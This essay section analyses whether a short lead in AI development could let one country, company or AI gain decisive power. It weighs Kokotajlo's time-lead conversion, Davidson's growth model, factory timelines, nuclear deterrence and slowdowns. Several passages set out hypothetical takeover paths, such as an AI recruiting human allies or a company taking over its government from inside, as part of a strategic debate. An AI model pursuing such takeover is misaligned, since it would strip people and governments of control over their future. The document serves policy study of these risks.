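The economist Robin Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias that a small project could not take over the world without improving its software faster than everyone else combined. He found it hard to see where that advantage would come from if better software also helped everyone outside the project innovate. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining that one blacksmith will create it and command a town to bow down, when industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of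 places.

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. In that discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times as productive. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a rise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

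### Thirty years at ten to a hundred times the speed

By 2019 Christiano was saying that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people inferred that no single project would dominate, because progress would be gradual and widely shared. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's description but argued that a single project could still dominate.

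His main claim was that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. By his account, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of 1910. On both his scale and CAISI's, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one.

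Nobody conquered the world in this way, he argued, because nobody was ever 30 years ahead. The leading countries were always close enough to keep one another in check. But if technology advances faster, a shorter lead contains the same amount of progress:

lead needed = 30 years ÷ speed-up

At 10 times the speed, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times, a lead of 0.3 years would be. Kokotajlo considered leads of that length fairly normal for technology projects. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world in a future like the one Christiano described.

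| Speed, compared with the industrial era | Lead worth 30 years | Worth of a five-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 30 years | 5 months |
| 10 times | 3 years | 4 years |
| 72 times | 5 months | 30 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 42 years |

By this measure, a lead as short as today's would be decisive only near the top of Christiano's range. Kokotajlo wrote that a six-month lead could be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so his figures imply a speed-up three times as large. He later withdrew his argument that a leader would probably keep its lead, measured in time, while everyone sped up, but he stood by the conversion.

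The speed in this formula is the speed of technology in general. ECI scores could rise very fast while ships, drones and factories improved at their usual pace. Turning an AI lead into military power therefore takes a second conversion, from AI capability into years of progress in physical technology. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from this step. In the fastest scenario she describes, highly superhuman AI takes only days, weeks or months to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a slower one, it takes several years. She suspects that most skeptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down. If they are right, a six-month AI lead would be worth little more than six months of ordinary progress.

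In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much military advantage a technological lead of decades can give. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. On that view, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's, or perhaps even a few months if AI improves fast enough.

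### An army without its economy

One reader objected that Kokotajlo's time-traveling Germany would soon run out of fuel. The Germany of 1939 depended on trade, reserves and industries that didn't exist in 1910, and the factories of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or rebuilt it within a year or two. The reader thought the tanks would have stopped for lack of gasoline, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

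The objection weakens the historical evidence more than the conclusion. A country that is ahead today can still draw on its own economy, and the coalition in the Gulf War had intact supply lines. But the coalition included countries much richer than Iraq, so the war doesn't isolate the value of better technology.

A version of the objection does apply to AI. Another reader pointed out that a company with a secret 30-year lead in software would still have to buy its chips, materials and machines from everyone else. An aircraft maker sent back 30 years would have the designs for its planes but not the suppliers. Kokotajlo compared whole countries that were ahead in everything, whereas a lead on the ECI is a lead only in AI capabilities.

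Winning battles is also easier than governing. Kokotajlo's first critic compared the American invasion of Afghanistan, which ended in political defeat, to a war across a 30-year gap. But participants in Grace's discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men each. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies were much of the reason they won. Kokotajlo didn't think the allies counted against the example, because an AI could recruit human allies too.

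### Countries, companies and coalitions

Christiano partly agreed with Kokotajlo. He thought a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. He didn't think a company could do the same, because one that kept its technology to itself would lose the income it needed for computers and energy, and competitors that sold theirs would outgrow it. A project would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined.

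Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies often fund unprofitable laboratories for years. He later added that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could take over from inside, partly through AI-assisted lobbying. So their disagreement was largely about whether a small actor could gain control of a large one, and a lag between models doesn't measure that.

The third premise of the optimistic argument, that domination requires being far ahead, ignores that a small lead could grow. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether a country could become dominant just by growing faster. If all economies grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes stay the same. But if growth keeps accelerating as economies get larger, the largest economy grows fastest and gets bigger relative to the others.

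Davidson's curve is also a runaway curve that goes to infinity on a certain date, and two countries following it stay a fixed time apart. Suppose the leader's curve reaches infinity in ten years and the follower's in 12. The leader's share of their combined output rises from 55% at the start to 75% after nine years and 95% five weeks before the leader's date, even though the follower stays exactly two years behind throughout.

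Trade complicates this, because when countries trade with one another, their growth is more like that of one large economy. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, but could pass half if it led in AI. There is a precedent in Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. However, the new technologies would spread to other countries, and Davidson tentatively thinks the leader would have to make a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent that.

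A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is less cautious. The commenter argues that once AIs do all the research, no human employees would be left to leak secrets. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a large condition, because threatened countries would probably attack or impose embargoes.

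Such a coalition could outweigh a leader that was ahead of each member separately. Kokotajlo thought rivals would struggle to pool their AI research because it depends on a few people talking face to face. Christiano expected a coalition to look much like today's world economy, held together by trade.

### Which questions need months and which need capability

Power depends on several kinds of contest, and they don't all depend on the same measure of a lead.

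| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whose AI wins if they compete today? | Capability gap, and how many copies each side can run |
| Can defenders get ready before followers have an ability? | Catch-up time, against the time the defense takes |
| How long can the leader pause without losing its lead? | Catch-up time |
| Who has a particular dangerous ability, and when? | The date each actor reaches that level |
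| Who has a new weapon or machine first? | Lead in months, and the time each side needs to build it |

When two AI systems compete directly, for example when one attacks a network that the other defends, the result depends on what each can do that day, not on how long the lead is in time. The best unit here is the share of contests each side wins, because it doesn't depend on how an index spaces its scores. The number of computers each side uses also matters, since a slightly weaker model running on ten times as many may find a flaw first.

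Defenders need calendar time to prepare. Software companies need days or weeks to write a patch, and often much longer to get users to install it. Legislatures can take years. If open-weight models will have a certain hacking ability in five months, defenders have five months to prepare, whether the capability gap is 2 points or 200. A larger gap might mean that the defenders' own AI is better at finding and fixing flaws, but that won't speed up a hospital's updates unless the hospital lets the AI install them.

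Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the same comparison for governments in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In his view, the danger depends on how quickly AI progress turns into an advantage in calendar time, compared with how quickly other states adapt. If they adapt too slowly, one side becomes temporarily vulnerable. Warning time also depends on what rivals can see. They would notice a country filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice its intelligence agencies starting to use much better AI on existing data.

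A leader can also use its lead to work on safety, and the relevant figure for this is the catch-up time, not the look-up lag. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month pause during very rapid progress to make sure new systems are under control. He thinks a two-year lead would give a country enough time for this, but a two-month lead would not.

Some dangers start at a fixed level of ability. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer because another model is 30 points better. The danger depends on when each actor gets a model that good, and with open-weight models everyone gets one at the same time. Suppose the leader is 10 points below the dangerous level, the follower is 15 points below it, and both gain 14 points a year. The leader gets there in 8.6 months and the follower 4.3 months later. If both improve ten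 times as fast, the leader gets there in 26 days and the follower 13 days later. The gap is 5 points in both cases, but a defense that takes three months is ready in time only in the slower one.

### A three-month lead and a two-year factory

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its AI designs a weapon that requires a new kind of factory, which takes two years to build. The follower's AI becomes capable of the same design three months later, and its factory also takes two years. Suppose also that the frontier gains either 14 points a year, as it does today, or ten times as much.

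| | Today's speed | Ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 3.5 points | 35 points |
| Frontier's gain during construction | 28 points | 280 points |
| Leader's factory opens before the follower's by | 3 months | 3 months |
| Follower can make the design before the leader's factory opens by | 21 months | 21 months |

A gap of 3.5 points is about the distance between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A gap of 35 points is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which took more than three years to cover. In tasks that run on existing computers, such as hacking or planning, the leader in the faster world would immediately have an enormous advantage.

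The factory gives it no such advantage. In both worlds the follower can study the weapon for 21 months before the first one leaves the leader's factory, and it can use that time to prepare a defense or start its own production. (Nobody should take the 280 points literally, since no one knows what such a score would mean, but the original design would probably be out of date by the time the factory opened.)

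This changes if better AI also speeds up construction. If the factory took two months to build, it would open a month before the follower could produce the design. The leader would still have the weapon to itself for three months, but the follower would no longer have a warning period in which it understood the design before the factory opened. A fast frontier therefore makes a short lead more dangerous in physical technology mainly by shortening construction time.

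Sytsma puts the current time to build a chip plant at 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data center at 1.25 to 5.5 years. AI could shorten these times, but perhaps not in proportion to its ECI score, because concrete would still need time to set and suppliers would still need time to deliver.

The follower may also already have a suitable factory. It could then start production in month three, as soon as it had the design, while the leader waited until month 24. So a country that is behind in AI can still be ahead in turning designs into machines. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Davidson expects much of the manufacturing made possible by American AI to take place abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there.

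### Nuclear weapons

A weaker country can deter a nuclear attack without matching the stronger one, if enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, told Rodriguez that this limits what a leader in AI could force on a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's estimate, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia considers vital.

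AI could weaken deterrence by finding all of a rival's weapons, disabling the networks that control them or improving missile defenses. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because radar barely works under water and the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles. An attacker would need to destroy every one at nearly the same moment, without having tested the plan on the real target. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60%. Even with a 99% chance for each, the chance of destroying all ten is 90%. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

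A rival can therefore stay safe while the capability gap grows, and then lose its protection when the leader's AI becomes good enough to find nearly everything. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably reach that level, and he expects better sensors, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage weapons, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Lalwani and Winter-Levy answer that the defender can respond, often cheaply, with decoys, netting over roads or launchers that drive faster. These responses take time, so a sudden advance is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. But the attacker's government also needs time to test the new systems and change its military plans, even if the AI improves overnight.

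The interview and Aschenbrenner's essay rest on judgment, because nobody has seen the kind of AI they discuss. Lalwani and Winter-Levy make the stronger case about present technology. Their point about testing would still apply to much better AI, since a leader would have to stake its survival on a system it had never fully tested. None of this protects companies, or countries without nuclear weapons. Power could stay divided among a few nuclear states while everyone else lost most of theirs.

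The first nuclear monopoly shows that a long lead can go unused. The United States had the bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to such a monopoly, and describes the leader's choice as attacking before the rival has the weapon or giving up the advantage. In Grace's discussion, one participant proposed that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another doubted this because the early American arsenal was small and the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders didn't believe the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack. The length of a lead in months is how long the leader has to act, but what the leader can do in that time depends on its weapons, production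 and politics.

### If progress slows down

A slowdown could come from technical limits or policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it. Whether a slowdown spreads power out depends on what happens to the lead.

| Frontier's pace | Gap, if the follower stays three months behind | Lag, if the follower stays 3.5 points behind |
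|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points a year | 0.35 points | 30 months |
| 14 points a year | 3.5 points | 3 months |
| 140 points a year | 35 points | 9 days |

If progress slows to a tenth of today's speed and the follower stays three months behind, the two would be practically equal, and neither would have much of an advantage in a direct contest. This is good for multipolarity, but it also puts more actors close to any dangerous capability level the leader reaches. Defenders would still have only three months before an ability spreads, although everyone would have more time to prepare before the leader first reaches it.

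If the follower instead stays 3.5 points behind, perhaps because it always has a smaller share of the world's computing power, direct contests are as uneven as before, but the follower now gets each new ability 30 months after the leader. Defenders would welcome the extra time, and so would a leader that wanted to make a temporary monopoly last. The factory, which takes two years to build, would open six months before the follower could produce the design. At today's speed, with the same gap, the follower could produce the design 21 months before the factory opened. A slowdown can therefore make it easier to dominate through physical technology, even though the capability gap hasn't grown.

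The outcome also depends on who slows down. If only the leader drops to 1.4 points a year and the follower continues at 14, a follower 3.5 points behind catches up in a little over three months. If all developers agree to stop at a certain level, the followers gradually reach it and the capability gap closes. Developers can still differ in computing power, and one with ten times as much can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model.
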